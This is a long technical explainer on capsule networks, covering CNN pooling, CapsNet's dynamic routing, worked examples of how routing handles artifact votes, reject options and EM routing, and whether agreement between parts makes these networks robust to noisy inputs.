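# Capsule networks, dynamic routing and robustness to noisy inputs

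## What is a capsule network, and why was it expected to resist noise?

A capsule network is an artificial neural network, used mainly to classify images, that represents the parts and objects in a picture with small groups of neurons called capsules. Each capsule outputs a short list of numbers that together indicate whether a particular part or object is present and what its pose is, meaning properties such as its position, size and orientation. A capsule for a whole object, such as a face, becomes active when the capsules for a mouth, a nose and an eye all predict the same pose for that face. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton developed the idea with several groups of colleagues from about 1990, and the best-known version, CapsNet, appeared in 2017.

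Hinton's main complaint about the standard image classifier was that it had to train on an object from many angles before it could recognise the object from all of them. A test for agreement between parts also looks like a way to ignore whatever does not belong, so researchers hoped that capsule networks would cope well with noise, clutter and faults in measurement.

### What a convolutional network keeps and discards

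The standard image classifier is the convolutional network, or CNN. It slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern the filter has learned, so the sums form a map of where that pattern occurs. Further layers apply filters to these maps. In a network trained on faces, the first layer might pick out edges, and a later one mouths and noses; the last layers turn these into a score for each class. Renzulli (2024) explains in *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* that copying each filter across the whole image lets the network recognise similar shapes in different places.

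Many CNNs have pooling layers between their filter layers. The usual kind, max-pooling, takes a small block of neighbouring numbers and keeps only the largest. If a mouth filter gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 at four adjacent positions, max-pooling passes on only the 0.9. The next layer receives strong evidence of a mouth somewhere in that block, but no record of which position it came from.

Lecture slides by Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, list two good reasons for pooling: the output barely changes when the mouth moves by a pixel, and the next layer has fewer inputs to process, which leaves room for more types of feature. But each round of pooling loses more information about position. After three rounds over two-by-two blocks, each remaining number stands for an eight-by-eight block of positions. A classifier that works from such coarse positions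 may accept a picture of a face with the mouth and an eye swapped. De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues (2022) call this the "Picasso problem" in *Learning with Capsules*.

The loss is partial. A CNN still has the rough layout of a face, because neighbouring blocks stay neighbours, and it can recover some precision if the blocks overlap. Hinton (2013) declares convolutional networks "doomed" in his lecture slides *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously*, but concedes that overlap "helps a bit".

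Another feature of max-pooling matters more for noise. It passes on the largest number in each block, whatever produced it, so a speck that activates the mouth filter can displace a weaker response from a real mouth. Later layers combine evidence from many blocks, which can average out much of the noise, but no step in a CNN explicitly checks whether the supposed mouth is where the nose implies it should be.

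### How parts predict a whole

A capsule network checks whether the parts of an object are in the right positions relative to each other. Take a simplified case in which a pose is only a position, measured in pixels from the top left of the image. The network has learned that the centre of a face lies 20 pixels above the mouth and 5 pixels above the nose. The mouth capsule detects a mouth 50 pixels across and 80 down, so it predicts a face centred at 50 across and 60 down. The nose capsule detects a nose at 50 across and 65 down, so it predicts the same centre. Because the predictions match, the face capsule becomes active. If somebody moves the mouth to the forehead, at 30 down, the mouth capsule predicts a centre at 10 down instead. Both parts are still present, but their predictions no longer match.

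The technical term for such a prediction is a vote. The part is the child capsule and the possible whole is the parent. When poses also include angle and size, a vote becomes a matrix multiplication, which Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011), in *Transforming Auto-encoders*, borrowed from computer graphics. Let T(mouth) be the matrix that relates the mouth to the viewer, and W(mouth) the learned matrix that relates mouths to faces. The parts are in the right arrangement for a face when

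T(mouth) × W(mouth) ≈ T(nose) × W(nose).

Each side is one part's estimate of T(face), and the average of the two is the network's estimate of how the face is placed.

This is why researchers hoped capsule networks would cope with changes in viewpoint. If the camera tilts, T(mouth) and T(nose) change together, but the W matrices stay the same because tilting the camera does not move the mouth or nose relative to the face. Both votes therefore rotate by the same amount and still match. In principle, a network that has learned the W matrices from upright faces can recognise tilted ones without training on them.

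A capsule also detects patterns differently from an ordinary neuron. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) explains that a standard network compares an incoming pattern with stored weights, while a capsule compares several incoming predictions with one another. A capsule is supposed to become active only when several predictions agree, whereas one very strong input can activate an ordinary neuron.

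A capsule's list of numbers can describe only one mouth, so each capsule must assume that its region of the image holds at most one instance of its part. In the 2011 paper, Hinton and colleagues called this a serious weakness and noted that two copies of a part with slightly different poses in the same region will always confuse the system. A false mouth created by noise right beside a real one would presumably confuse it too.

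### From parsing images to CapsNet

The idea took a long time to become a working classifier. In 1990 Zemel, Mozer and Hinton described a network called TRAFFIC that already had the central design feature, with neural activity representing poses and fixed weights representing the relation between part and whole. In *Learning to Parse Images* (1999), Hinton, Ghahramani and Teh concluded that TRAFFIC handled viewpoint well but had no good way to determine which parts belonged to which objects.

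Their own proposal was to describe an image with a parse tree, like those used in grammar. Just as a sentence's parse tree assigns each word to a phrase and each phrase to the sentence, an image's parse tree would assign the mouth to the face and the face to the person. They added a rule that each part belongs to at most one object, which holds for opaque things. They trained a small network on single handwritten digits (2, 3, 4 and 5) and then tested it on 120 images of two digits printed exactly on top of each other. The network got 21.7% wrong, and one of the three researchers got 19.2% wrong on the same test. The simulation left out the pose variables, so agreement about pose played no part in the network's result.

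The 2011 paper introduced the word "capsule" in its present sense. It dealt with an earlier step, learning to turn pixels into poses without pose labels. The network was given an image and a known shift, for example two pixels to the right, and trained to draw the shifted image. Each capsule computed three numbers from the image: x, y and the probability that its part was present. The system added the known shift to x and y before drawing. The drawing could be correct only if x and y behaved as coordinates, so training made them do so. The method worked with 30 capsules on images of digits, but the network did not classify the images, and someone had to supply the shift.

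In an undated interview from shortly before the next step, DeepLearning.AI's *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Hinton said that he kept submitting papers about capsules and that "they all get rejected". Then Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, published CapsNet, which learned from labelled images alone. It has three layers:

1. An ordinary convolutional layer with 256 filters.
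2. A layer of 1,152 child capsules, each of which outputs eight numbers.
3. A layer of ten parent capsules, one for each digit from 0 to 9, each of which outputs 16 numbers.

The length of a capsule's vector represents the probability that its part or digit is present, and the direction represents the pose. Dynamic routing, a short repeated calculation between the second and third layers, sends more of each child capsule's output to the parent capsules whose current output matches its vote. On the standard digit test, CapsNet had an error rate of 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a CNN with about four times as many parameters.

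CapsNet's training does not specify which part each capsule should represent. Mouths and noses are examples used to explain the design, and a child capsule in the trained network may represent a fragment of a stroke or nothing a person could name. Sabour and colleagues wrote that routing carves a parse tree out of a fixed network, but when Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) looked for such trees in trained CapsNets, in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, they did not find them.

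### The argument that agreement filters out noise

Hinton claimed several times that capsules filter out irrelevant votes. In the DeepLearning.AI interview, he said that two matching votes are probably right because "agreement in a high dimensional space is very unlikely", and he called this very different from the usual way of filtering. The 2018 paper describes the task as finding tight clusters of votes "in a mist of irrelevant votes". The abstract of Hinton's talk *Capsule Networks* (2019) calls the property "coincidence filtering" and makes the strongest claim, that a capsule can "completely ignore irrelevant predictions".

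These passages describe irrelevant votes that arise even in a clean image, not votes caused by sensor noise. They arise because a child capsule votes for many parents but can belong to only one. In an interview published by Smith in 2021, *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton on his Latest Research and the Future of AI*, Hinton gives the example of a circle that could be an eye or a wheel, and so has to vote for both faces and cars. We need a further argument to extend the claim from wrong votes by real parts to votes by parts that do not exist, which is roughly as follows.

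1. Noise makes some child capsules report parts that are absent, or report real parts with the wrong pose. (Empirical.)
2. The votes from these stray reports rarely agree with one another or with the votes from real parts, because a pose has many dimensions. (Partly arithmetic, partly empirical.)
3. Routing gives little weight to votes that disagree with the rest, so the stray votes hardly affect the result. (The aim of the design; how far a trained network achieves it is empirical.)
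4. Enough real parts survive the noise, with accurate poses, to form a cluster of their own. (Empirical, and usually left unsaid.)

If all four hold, the network should give the same answer for a noisy image as for a clean one.

Stray votes are much less likely to agree by chance in a pose space with many dimensions, which supports the second premise. If each coordinate of two stray votes is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the chance that both votes land in the same tenth of the range is 1 in 10 for one coordinate and 1 in 100 for two. For 16 coordinates, the number in a CapsNet digit capsule, it is 1 in 10 million billion. The 1,152 child capsules form about 663,000 pairs, of which some 6,600 would match by accident in two dimensions and practically none in 16.

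The weak point is the assumption of independence. Speckle that strikes each pixel at random may come close to meeting it, but an artifact, meaning a structured disturbance from the measurement itself, does not. An eye blink in a brain recording, for example, affects many sensors at once and in a related way. The votes also pass through learned matrices, which can push different inputs towards the same output. In the extreme case, which Hinton and colleagues discuss in an appendix to the 2018 paper, the matrices shrink to zero and every vote is identical. Training on labels prevents that collapse, but training on clean images does not specifically discourage agreement among votes caused by noise.

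The first and fourth premises depend on layers that don't use agreement. In CapsNet, convolutional filters turn the pixels into child capsules, and any damage that noise does there comes before the first vote. Sabour and colleagues called this stage "a very different type of computation" from assembling parts into wholes, which is what capsules are for. Routing can discard a falsely detected mouth, but it cannot restore a real one that blur has wiped out.

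A detail of the design complicates the third premise. The shares of its output that a child capsule sends to its parents, called coupling coefficients, must add up to 1, so even a stray child has to distribute its whole output among the ten digits. In the paper that introduced CapsNet, Sabour and colleagues added a "none-of-the-above" option to absorb such output when they turned to photographs, and it helped. They still reported that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, and do better when the network can model the clutter than when it can only discard it. This counts against expecting the network to act as a noise filter.

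### Four meanings of "robust"

Contamination and transformation of an input are different problems, and the case for capsule networks is much stronger for one than for the other. Writers on capsule networks often treat robustness as one property. For example, Khoulqi and El Ouazzani (2025) write in *Advancing Medical Decision-Making with AI* that capsule networks retain geometric information "even with high amounts of contamination or topological transformations". The literature mixes four kinds of change.

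Corruption is damage not designed to fool the model, such as sensor noise, blur, compression and artifacts. In a typical test, *RECAP*, a 2026 paper on another type of network, applies 15 corruptions to images of digits, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital), and every model trains on clean images only. The four premises are about this kind of change. The boundary is a little unclear, since one of the 15 is an elastic distortion that bends the digit's shape.

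An affine transformation shifts, rotates, stretches or shears the image. The case for capsules is strongest for these changes, because all the poses change together and the votes should still agree. This reasoning does not involve filtering anything out, so the success of capsules with rotated digits does not show how well they handle noise.

When an image contains overlap or clutter, the unwanted material consists of real objects with real parts. A second face behind the first, for example, produces votes that agree with each other. The network has to assign each part to the correct object, and the rarity of accidental agreement helps only somewhat with that.

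Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model misclassify them. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the output can search for changes that make false votes agree. The network is therefore not guaranteed to resist such an attack, even if false votes are very unlikely to agree by chance.

Two papers launched the modern versions of capsule networks, one by Sabour and colleagues in 2017 and one by Hinton and colleagues in 2018. The first tested affine transformations and overlapping digits, and the second tested new viewpoints and adversarial examples. Neither reports a test on images with random noise, so the evidence on corruption had to come from other groups.

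Five collections of images recur in these experiments:

- MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels on a plain background.
- affNIST consists of MNIST digits, each with a small random affine transformation, and serves to test networks that have trained on untransformed or merely shifted digits.
- MultiMNIST overlays two MNIST digits of different classes in one 36-by-36 image, so that the boxes around them overlap by 80% on average.
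- smallNORB has 48,600 pairs of grey stereo photographs of 50 toys (animals, humans, airplanes, trucks and cars), all painted matte green and photographed from 162 angles under six lighting conditions.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with backgrounds so varied that Sabour and colleagues partly blamed them for CapsNet's poorer result there, an error rate of 10.6%.

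## How does dynamic routing weigh the evidence from each part?

In CapsNet, a child capsule's influence on a parent is the length of its vote multiplied by its coupling coefficient, which is the share of its output that goes to that parent. The convolutional layers and the learned matrices determine the vote's length, while dynamic routing computes the coupling coefficient afresh for every image. A stray part does little harm if either its vote or its coupling coefficient is small.

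### The layers in detail

CapsNet takes a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit. The first layer applies 256 9-by-9-pixel filters at every position where they fit inside the image, and replaces negative results with zero. This produces a 20-by-20 grid with 256 numbers at each point.

The second layer is also a convolution, with another 256 filters. Each filter covers a nine-by-nine area of that grid and moves two steps at a time, which leaves a six-by-six grid. Sabour and colleagues split the 256 numbers at each grid point into 32 groups of eight. Each group is a child capsule, which they call a primary capsule, and there are 1,152 in total (6 × 6 × 32). All 36 grid points use the same filters, so the network can detect each of 32 types of part at any of these points. A child's place in the grid already indicates roughly where its part is.

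Each child votes for the ten digit capsules in the third layer through ten separate matrices, each of which turns eight numbers into 16 and so has 128 weights. The 11,520 matrices together have about 1.5 million weights. The second convolution, an ordinary one that runs before any routing, has 5.3 million, more than three quarters of the 6.8 million in the whole CapsNet classifier.

The layer sizes also affect whether stray votes are independent. Each child capsule depends on a patch of 17 by 17 pixels, over a third of the image. These patches overlap, so the central 49 pixels feed all 1,152 children. One damaged pixel there can alter every vote. Because these alterations share a cause, they are more likely to agree than independent ones would be, which weakens the argument from chance.

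### From votes to a pose

Let u(i) be the eight numbers that child i outputs, and W(i,j) the matrix that links it to parent j. The child's vote for that parent is

vote(i,j) = W(i,j) × u(i).

Halving the length of u(i) halves the length of each of the child's ten votes, so a child that has detected almost nothing has almost no influence, whatever its share.

To work out the shares, the network keeps a score b(i,j) for each pair of child and parent. All the scores start at zero, and a function called the softmax converts them into coupling coefficients:

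c(i,j) = exp(b(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(b(i,k)),

where the sum runs over all ten parents. One child's coefficients always add up to 1, and at the start each is 0.1. If one parent's score is higher than another's by 1, its share is about 2.7 times as large. Sabour and colleagues also allowed for starting scores that the network learns in training, but found equal ones good enough for MNIST.

Each parent then adds up the votes, weighted by the shares, and applies the squashing function to the total:

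s(j) = Σᵢ c(i,j) × vote(i,j)

v(j) = [ |s(j)|² / (1 + |s(j)|²) ] × [ s(j) / |s(j)| ].

The first bracket sets the total's new length, and the second keeps its direction. A total of length 0.1 shrinks to 0.01, a total of length 1 to 0.5, and a total of length 3 to 0.9. The result, v(j), is the parent's current output.

Finally, the network compares each vote with that output and adds the result to the score:

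b(i,j) ← b(i,j) + v(j) · vote(i,j).

The dot stands for the scalar product, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when the vote points roughly the same way as the parent, zero when the two are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. (EM routing, a later rule, instead uses how tightly the votes cluster.) The network then recalculates the shares from the new scores and repeats the cycle.

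Each cycle is called a routing iteration, or pass. The first pass uses equal shares, so a network with one pass does no selective routing, and a network with three passes changes the shares twice. After the last pass, the parent with the longest vector gives the answer. The matrices stay fixed during routing. Renzulli notes that the procedure runs in testing as well as in training. Researchers still use these formulas, and *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) describes a fruit-recognition system that routes this way.

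A parent's length is supposed to reflect agreement, but the formulas measure agreement only indirectly. Opposed votes cancel in the sum and shorten the parent, but votes at right angles do not cancel, and two random directions in 16 dimensions are usually fairly close to a right angle. If all 1,152 children cast votes of length 1 in random directions, with shares of 0.1, the total has a typical length of 0.1 × √1,152, or about 3.4, which squashes to 0.92. The digit would look almost certainly present although no two parts agreed about it. If the votes were only 0.1 long, random ones would produce a parent of length 0.10 and unanimous ones a parent of length 0.99. Length can therefore separate agreement from chance only if the votes have a suitable scale. Training sets that scale, and the usual experiment trains on clean images.

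### A worked example with an artifact

In a simple example with two parent capsules, A and B, each pose is just two numbers. Child capsules 1 and 2 are real parts of A, so their predictions match for A's pose but not for B's. Child 3 is active only because of an artifact.

| | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Child 2 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Artifact | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

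With two parents, all shares start at 0.5. A's total is therefore (1, 0.5), which has a length of 1.12 that the squashing function reduces to 0.56. It points 27 degrees from (1, 0), the pose the real parts support. For B, the votes of children 1 and 2 cancel, so its total is (0.5, 0) and its output has a length of 0.20.

Next come the agreements. A's output is about (0.50, 0.25), so children 1 and 2 each have an agreement of 0.50 with A. Their votes are at right angles to B's output, so they have none with B. The artifact has an agreement of 0.25 with A and 0.20 with B. After these updates, children 1 and 2 send 62% of their output to A, and the artifact sends 51%. The three passes give:

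| Pass | Share of children 1 and 2 to A | Artifact's share to A | Length of A | Tilt of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 27° | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 22° | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 19° | 0.18 |

Routing has helped, since A is longer, B is slightly shorter, and A's pose is closer to the correct one. But the artifact's share to A has also gone up. A's pose improves only because the real parts' shares to A have gone up faster.

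The artifact moves towards A for two reasons. First, its vote for B matches B's direction exactly, but B is short, and a poor match with a long parent can score higher than a perfect match with a short one. Second, A tilts towards (0, 1) only because of the artifact's own vote, and without that tilt the artifact's agreement with A would be zero. This example exaggerates the second effect, because one child in three has far more influence than one in 1,152. The effect becomes realistic when an artifact disturbs many children in a similar way.

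The stray vote makes the network slightly more confident in A, because a vote at right angles to the others adds length. Without the artifact, A would have finished at a length of 0.69 rather than 0.72. Routing deals better with a vote that directly opposes the others. If the artifact had voted (−1, 0) for A, its share to A would have dropped to 0.40 on the second pass.

Now make the artifact's vote for A three times as long, (0, 3), and leave everything else alone.

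| Pass | Share of children 1 and 2 to A | Artifact's share to A | Length of A | Tilt of A | Length of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 56° | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 65° | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 65° | 0.00 |

This time routing makes the pose worse. The artifact's long vote pulls A's pose towards itself on the first pass, then agrees strongly with that pose and so gains a larger share. Vote length affects both the weighted sum and the agreement score. In this example, the second pass increases the tilt once the artifact's vote is about 1.7 times as long as the others.

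Such differences in length could easily arise. Squashing keeps the length of a child's output below 1, but a faint real part might still have a length of 0.3 and a strong artifact 0.9. The matrices can also stretch one child's output more than another's.

Parent A still has the longer output vector in both runs, so the network would still give the right class. The error in A's pose would matter more in a network with further capsule layers, where A would be a child and vote with the wrong pose.

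As the example shows, parents compete for each child, and a child's weight shifts away from one parent only to the extent that another has a higher score. No step compares the children and removes the odd one out. In the first run, the artifact's share of the total weight going to A falls from 33% to 26%. *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) gives the common view that adaptive weighting makes noisy capsules "contribute less" while informative ones dominate, which is true of the first run in relative terms but false of the second.

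Khoulqi and El Ouazzani give a similar example with two children and two parents, but they make a mistake in the squashing step. They turn a total of (0.85, 0.20) into (0.78, 0.18), but the formula gives (0.42, 0.10). They conclude that both children shift towards the second parent. With the correct figures, the two children shift towards different parents, each by less than one percentage point.

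### What training rewards

In the MNIST version, routing has no learned weights of its own, so its success depends on the votes it receives. Training adjusts the filters and matrices to reduce two losses, or measures of error.

The margin loss concerns only the lengths of the parent capsules. For digit k it is

L(k) = T(k) × max(0, 0.9 − |v(k)|)² + 0.5 × (1 − T(k)) × max(0, |v(k)| − 0.1)²,

where T(k) is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 if it is not. The capsule for a digit that is present incurs a penalty if it is shorter than 0.9, and the capsule for an absent digit incurs one if it is longer than 0.1. The factor of 0.5 stops the many absent digits from shrinking every capsule early in training. Sabour and colleagues add up the ten losses rather than making the digits share a fixed total, so that the network can report two digits in one picture.

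If A is the correct class in the worked example, the first run has a margin loss of about 0.04. The second run has a loss of zero, because A is longer than 0.9 and B is shorter than 0.1. By this measure the network does better with the large artifact, even though A's pose is 65 degrees off.

The reconstruction loss does depend on the pose. During training, the network sets the outputs of the nine wrong digit capsules to zero and passes the correct one to a decoder, a small ordinary network that tries to redraw the input. The decoder has layers of 512, 1,024 and 784 units, and the last layer has one unit per pixel. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the drawing and the image. Sabour and colleagues multiply it by 0.0005 so that it does not swamp the margin loss:

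total loss = Σₖ L(k) + 0.0005 × Σ (drawn pixel − actual pixel)².

A badly wrong pose would lead the decoder to draw the wrong shape, so this loss favors votes that carry accurate information. To find out what a capsule's 16 numbers represent, Sabour and colleagues changed them one at a time, in steps of 0.05, and looked at the resulting drawings. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others affected stroke thickness, slant or a local detail such as the size of the loop in a 6. CapsNet's pose is thus a set of properties useful for redrawing digits, only some of which are geometric in the sense of the face example.

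They also observed that the drawings kept many details of the digit "while smoothing the noise". That is plausible, since 16 numbers cannot store 784 independent pixels. But the drawings came from ordinary MNIST digits, and the decoder works from a pose the network has already computed, so noise could still have affected the choice of digit even when the drawing is smooth. Other researchers have since used poor reconstructions to flag inputs that somebody may have tampered with.

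### Why three passes

Sabour and colleagues recommended three routing iterations for all experiments because the scores changed very little after the first few. After 500 rounds of training on MNIST, the average score changed by 0.007 on the second iteration and by only 0.00001 on the fifth. Three iterations also worked better than one when they trained on CIFAR-10, where the loss fell faster and further. They advised against many more because extra iterations tended to make the network overfit, or fit the training images at the expense of new ones.

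Neither argument shows that three passes are best for unseen images. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses training loss and doesn't test two passes. On the MNIST test images, three passes beat one only when the network also used the reconstruction loss, with an error rate of 0.25% against 0.29%. Without that loss, the error rate was 0.35% for three passes and 0.34% for one.

Later tests mostly support three passes as a default, by small margins. *Capsules for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2020) tried one to four passes in a network that outlines structures in medical images. The overlap with the correct outline was 88.2% with one pass, 88.6% with two, 88.9% with three and 87.7% with four. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.4 points, so the first three results are hard to tell apart. In *Investigating Capsule Networks with Dynamic Routing for Text Classification* (2018), Zhao, Ye and colleagues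 used a modified form of dynamic routing to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and got 81.4% right with one pass, 82.3% with three and 81.6% with five.

The average change of 0.007 also suggests that routing barely changes how a typical child divides its output. A score that rises by 0.007 lifts a share of 0.1 to about 0.1006. An average can hide a few large changes, but Zhao, Kleinhans and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in individual shares in trained networks, reported in *Capsule Networks with Max-Min Normalization*. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images they plotted, most shares were still at 0.1 after the last pass, and only a few had moved much. They also found that accuracy fell on all five of their datasets as they added passes to the standard procedure. More passes can also lead to the opposite extreme, polarization, in which each child sends its whole output to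 one parent.

If most shares stay near 0.1, CapsNet weights most votes nearly equally. Any resistance to noise would then have to come from the few shares that change substantially, or from the filters and matrices that determine the votes.

### No place for parts that belong nowhere

Sabour and colleagues compare routing to attention, in that a capsule can attend to some of the active capsules below it and ignore others. It cannot ignore any of them completely, though, because every share is above zero, as the exponential of a number is always positive.

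Yang, Li and Yu (2021), in *Routing Towards Discriminative Power of Class Capsules*, point out two assumptions behind this design. The first is that no child should count against a parent, which they say makes it hard to express that a certain part never occurs in a certain object. This criticism is slightly overstated, because a matrix can produce a vote that points the opposite way and shortens the parent. The second is that parents are active for good reasons. A child's share goes up for whichever parent best matches its vote, even if that parent represents the wrong class and should not be active. They were thinking mainly of early training, when many parents are wrong, but the same could happen when noise activates the wrong parent.

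Sabour and colleagues tried to fix this for CIFAR-10 by adding a "none-of-the-above" option to the softmax. This eleventh entry corresponds to no class, and output sent there contributes to no parent. They did not report how much it helped. Their CIFAR-10 result combined seven networks, and they described it as about what convolutional networks achieved when first applied to the dataset.

An extra entry does not by itself attract stray parts. Suppose the first run of the worked example had a third option whose score stayed at zero. Each child would start by sending a third of its output there. By the third pass, the artifact sends only 28%, because its slight agreement with both A and B raises their scores above zero. The real parts send 25%, which is only slightly less. A ends up shorter, at 0.54, and its tilt is 21 degrees, slightly worse than the 19 degrees without the option. For the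 option to be useful, either training has to produce matrices that give background parts short or opposed votes for the real classes, or the option has to be a capsule that can learn what background looks like.

Zhao and colleagues used both versions in their text experiments, adding an "orphan" category, which is a learned parent for background words, and a softmax with a spare entry that has no weights of its own. The words most strongly connected to the orphan included "the", "and", "said" and "for", as one would hope, but "gulf" and "billion" were also among the top 20. On the film reviews, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 81.9% without the orphan and to 81.7% without the spare entry. The test had about 1,100 reviews, so those differences amount to four to seven reviews.

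"Investigating Capsule Networks with Dynamic Routing for Text Classification" argues that an orphan category, an extra class for background material, should work better for text than for images, because the same few function words appear in almost every document, whereas pictures have no single consistent background. By that reasoning, a reject option learns to recognise particular things to reject, so a network trained only on clean images has had no chance to learn what sensor noise looks like.

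Zhao and colleagues at Ford tried another remedy, replacing the softmax with a formula that sets each child's lowest share to exactly 0 and its highest to 1, without requiring the shares to add up to a fixed total. A parent can then receive nothing from a child. Accuracy improved on all five datasets, and they stressed that it improved most where the background was not blank. It rose from 89.1% to 93.1% on MNIST digits with added backgrounds and from 73.7% to 75.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with a rise from 99.3% to 99.6% on plain MNIST.

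The pattern is less clear when the improvement is measured as a proportion of the errors. The new formula removed about 37% of the errors on both digits with backgrounds and plain digits, but only 9% on CIFAR-10. Besides adding the ability to reject, it lets one child support several parents fully and turns small differences in score into large differences in share. The experiment therefore shows that the softmax was limiting CapsNet's accuracy, but not whether the missing reject option was the reason.

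A deeper problem than the softmax is that a capsule network "likes to account for everything in the image", as Sabour and colleagues put it. They wrote that capsules share this drawback with generative models, which learn to produce whole images and so must represent the background as well as the object. Modelling the clutter worked better than discarding it, but the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 were too varied for a network of reasonable size to model.

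To model noise as clutter, a network would need capsules that represent the noise itself. That might work for an artifact with a recurring shape, such as an eye blink, if the training data contained enough examples. Random speckle has no such shape for a capsule to represent.

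## Do other routing rules handle stray votes better?

Dynamic routing gives a long vote extra weight whether or not other votes support it. EM routing, which Hinton, Sabour and Frosst published in 2018, scores a parent by how tightly its votes cluster, so a vote far from the rest can lose almost all its influence on that parent. Later rules change how the network measures the cluster or drop the comparison between children.

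### How EM routing scores a cluster

A capsule in the 2018 network has a pose, which is a four-by-four matrix, and a separate activation, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that its part is present. The learned matrices that produce the votes are also four by four. The procedure takes its name from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for finding clusters, and treats each parent as a Gaussian (a bell curve) fitted to the 16 numbers in each vote. One pass has four steps:

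1. Each child divides its output among the parents, equally on the first pass. The network multiplies these shares by the child's activation to get the weights R(i,j).
2. For each parent, the network calculates the weighted mean μ and standard deviation σ of the votes in each of the 16 coordinates. The mean becomes the parent's pose.
3. A cost comparison sets the parent's activation.
4. Each child's shares change in proportion to a(j) × p(i,j), where a(j) is the parent's activation and p(i,j) is the height of the parent's bell curve at the child's vote.

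The comparison in step 3 asks which of two descriptions of the votes is shorter. If the parent stays off, each vote has to be described separately at a fixed price. If the parent switches on, there is one charge for stating its mean and spread, and each vote then costs only as much as its deviation from the mean. The squared deviations, divided by the variance that the network has just computed from them, always average to the same constant. Only the logarithm of the spread is left:

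cost(j) = Σₕ (β_u + ln σ(j,h)) × Σᵢ R(i,j)

a(j) = logistic(λ × (β_a − cost(j))).

The sum over h covers the 16 coordinates. The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. Training sets the parameters β_u and β_a, while λ rises on a fixed schedule to make the decision sharper with each pass.

Suppose poses have one coordinate, with β_u = −1, β_a = −2 and λ = 1. Five fully active real parts vote 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 for parent A, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 for parent B. Both sets of votes have a mean of 5, but their standard deviations are 0.14 and 2.83. If each part is split equally between the two parents, A's activation is above 0.99 and B's is 0.11.

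Now add a stray child that votes 8 for A and 6 for B.

| Pass | Stray's share to A | Mean of A | Spread of A | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 5.29 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 5.05 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At first, the stray vote increases A's uncertainty, whereas in the CapsNet example it lengthened the parent's vector. By the third pass, the stray vote has almost no weight in A, and A's mean is almost back at 5.

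A more extreme stray vote loses its share sooner. If the stray vote for A is 14, A's activation is only 0.07 on the first pass, but the stray vote's share drops to 3% on the second pass and to almost zero on the third, when A's mean is 5.00. Dynamic routing, by contrast, raised a long artifact vote's share to 98%.

The last column of the table is less reassuring, because B's activation would reach 0.79 by the fifth pass although only the stray vote supports it. Each child's shares still add up to 1, so the stray goes to B as it leaves A. It soon forms a cluster there almost by itself, and a single vote has no spread.

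The same thing happens in real networks. Gritzman (2019), in *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing"*, found that parents with only one child appeared consistently in training with three or more routing passes, and never with one or two. A variance of zero makes the logarithm undefined and crashes the calculation, so he added 0.0001 to every variance. That prevents the crash, but a lone vote still counts as a very tight cluster.

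### What was wrong with the 2017 method

Hinton and colleagues had three criticisms of dynamic routing, their own earlier method.

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (2018) first criticizes dynamic routing for using a vector's length as a probability. This requires an "unprincipled" squashing function, which rules out any sensible quantity that the routing steps minimize. In EM routing, every step reduces a quantity called the free energy. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) has since answered this criticism by giving a function that dynamic routing minimizes and proving that the procedure converges. However, the routing shares can converge with an artifact still attached to the parent capsule.

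"Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" also objects that dynamic routing measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which barely distinguishes a good match from a very good one. The cosine rises only from 0.985 at 10 degrees to 0.996 at 5 degrees. In EM routing, by contrast, halving the spread in all 16 coordinates lowers the cost by about 11 for every child, however tight the cluster already is.

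But this description of the old measure is wrong. In the 2017 paper, Sabour and colleagues wrote that the agreement "is simply the scalar product", which depends on length as well as angle. The criticism is fair for votes of equal length, but it does not cover the more serious problem of long stray votes.

The remaining criticism is that linking two poses of 16 numbers takes 256 weights if the poses are vectors, but only 16 if they are four-by-four matrices.

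### Results on smallNORB

Hinton and colleagues tested EM routing mainly on smallNORB, the photographs of green toys. Their network had 310,000 parameters and an error rate of 1.8%. Their own CNN, with 4.2 million parameters, had an error rate of 5.2%, and CapsNet had 2.7%. The best earlier result was 2.56%. The paper's headline claim of 45% fewer errors than that result is based on an error rate of 1.4%, which the network reached by averaging its answers over several crops of each test image. With one crop, the reduction is 30%.

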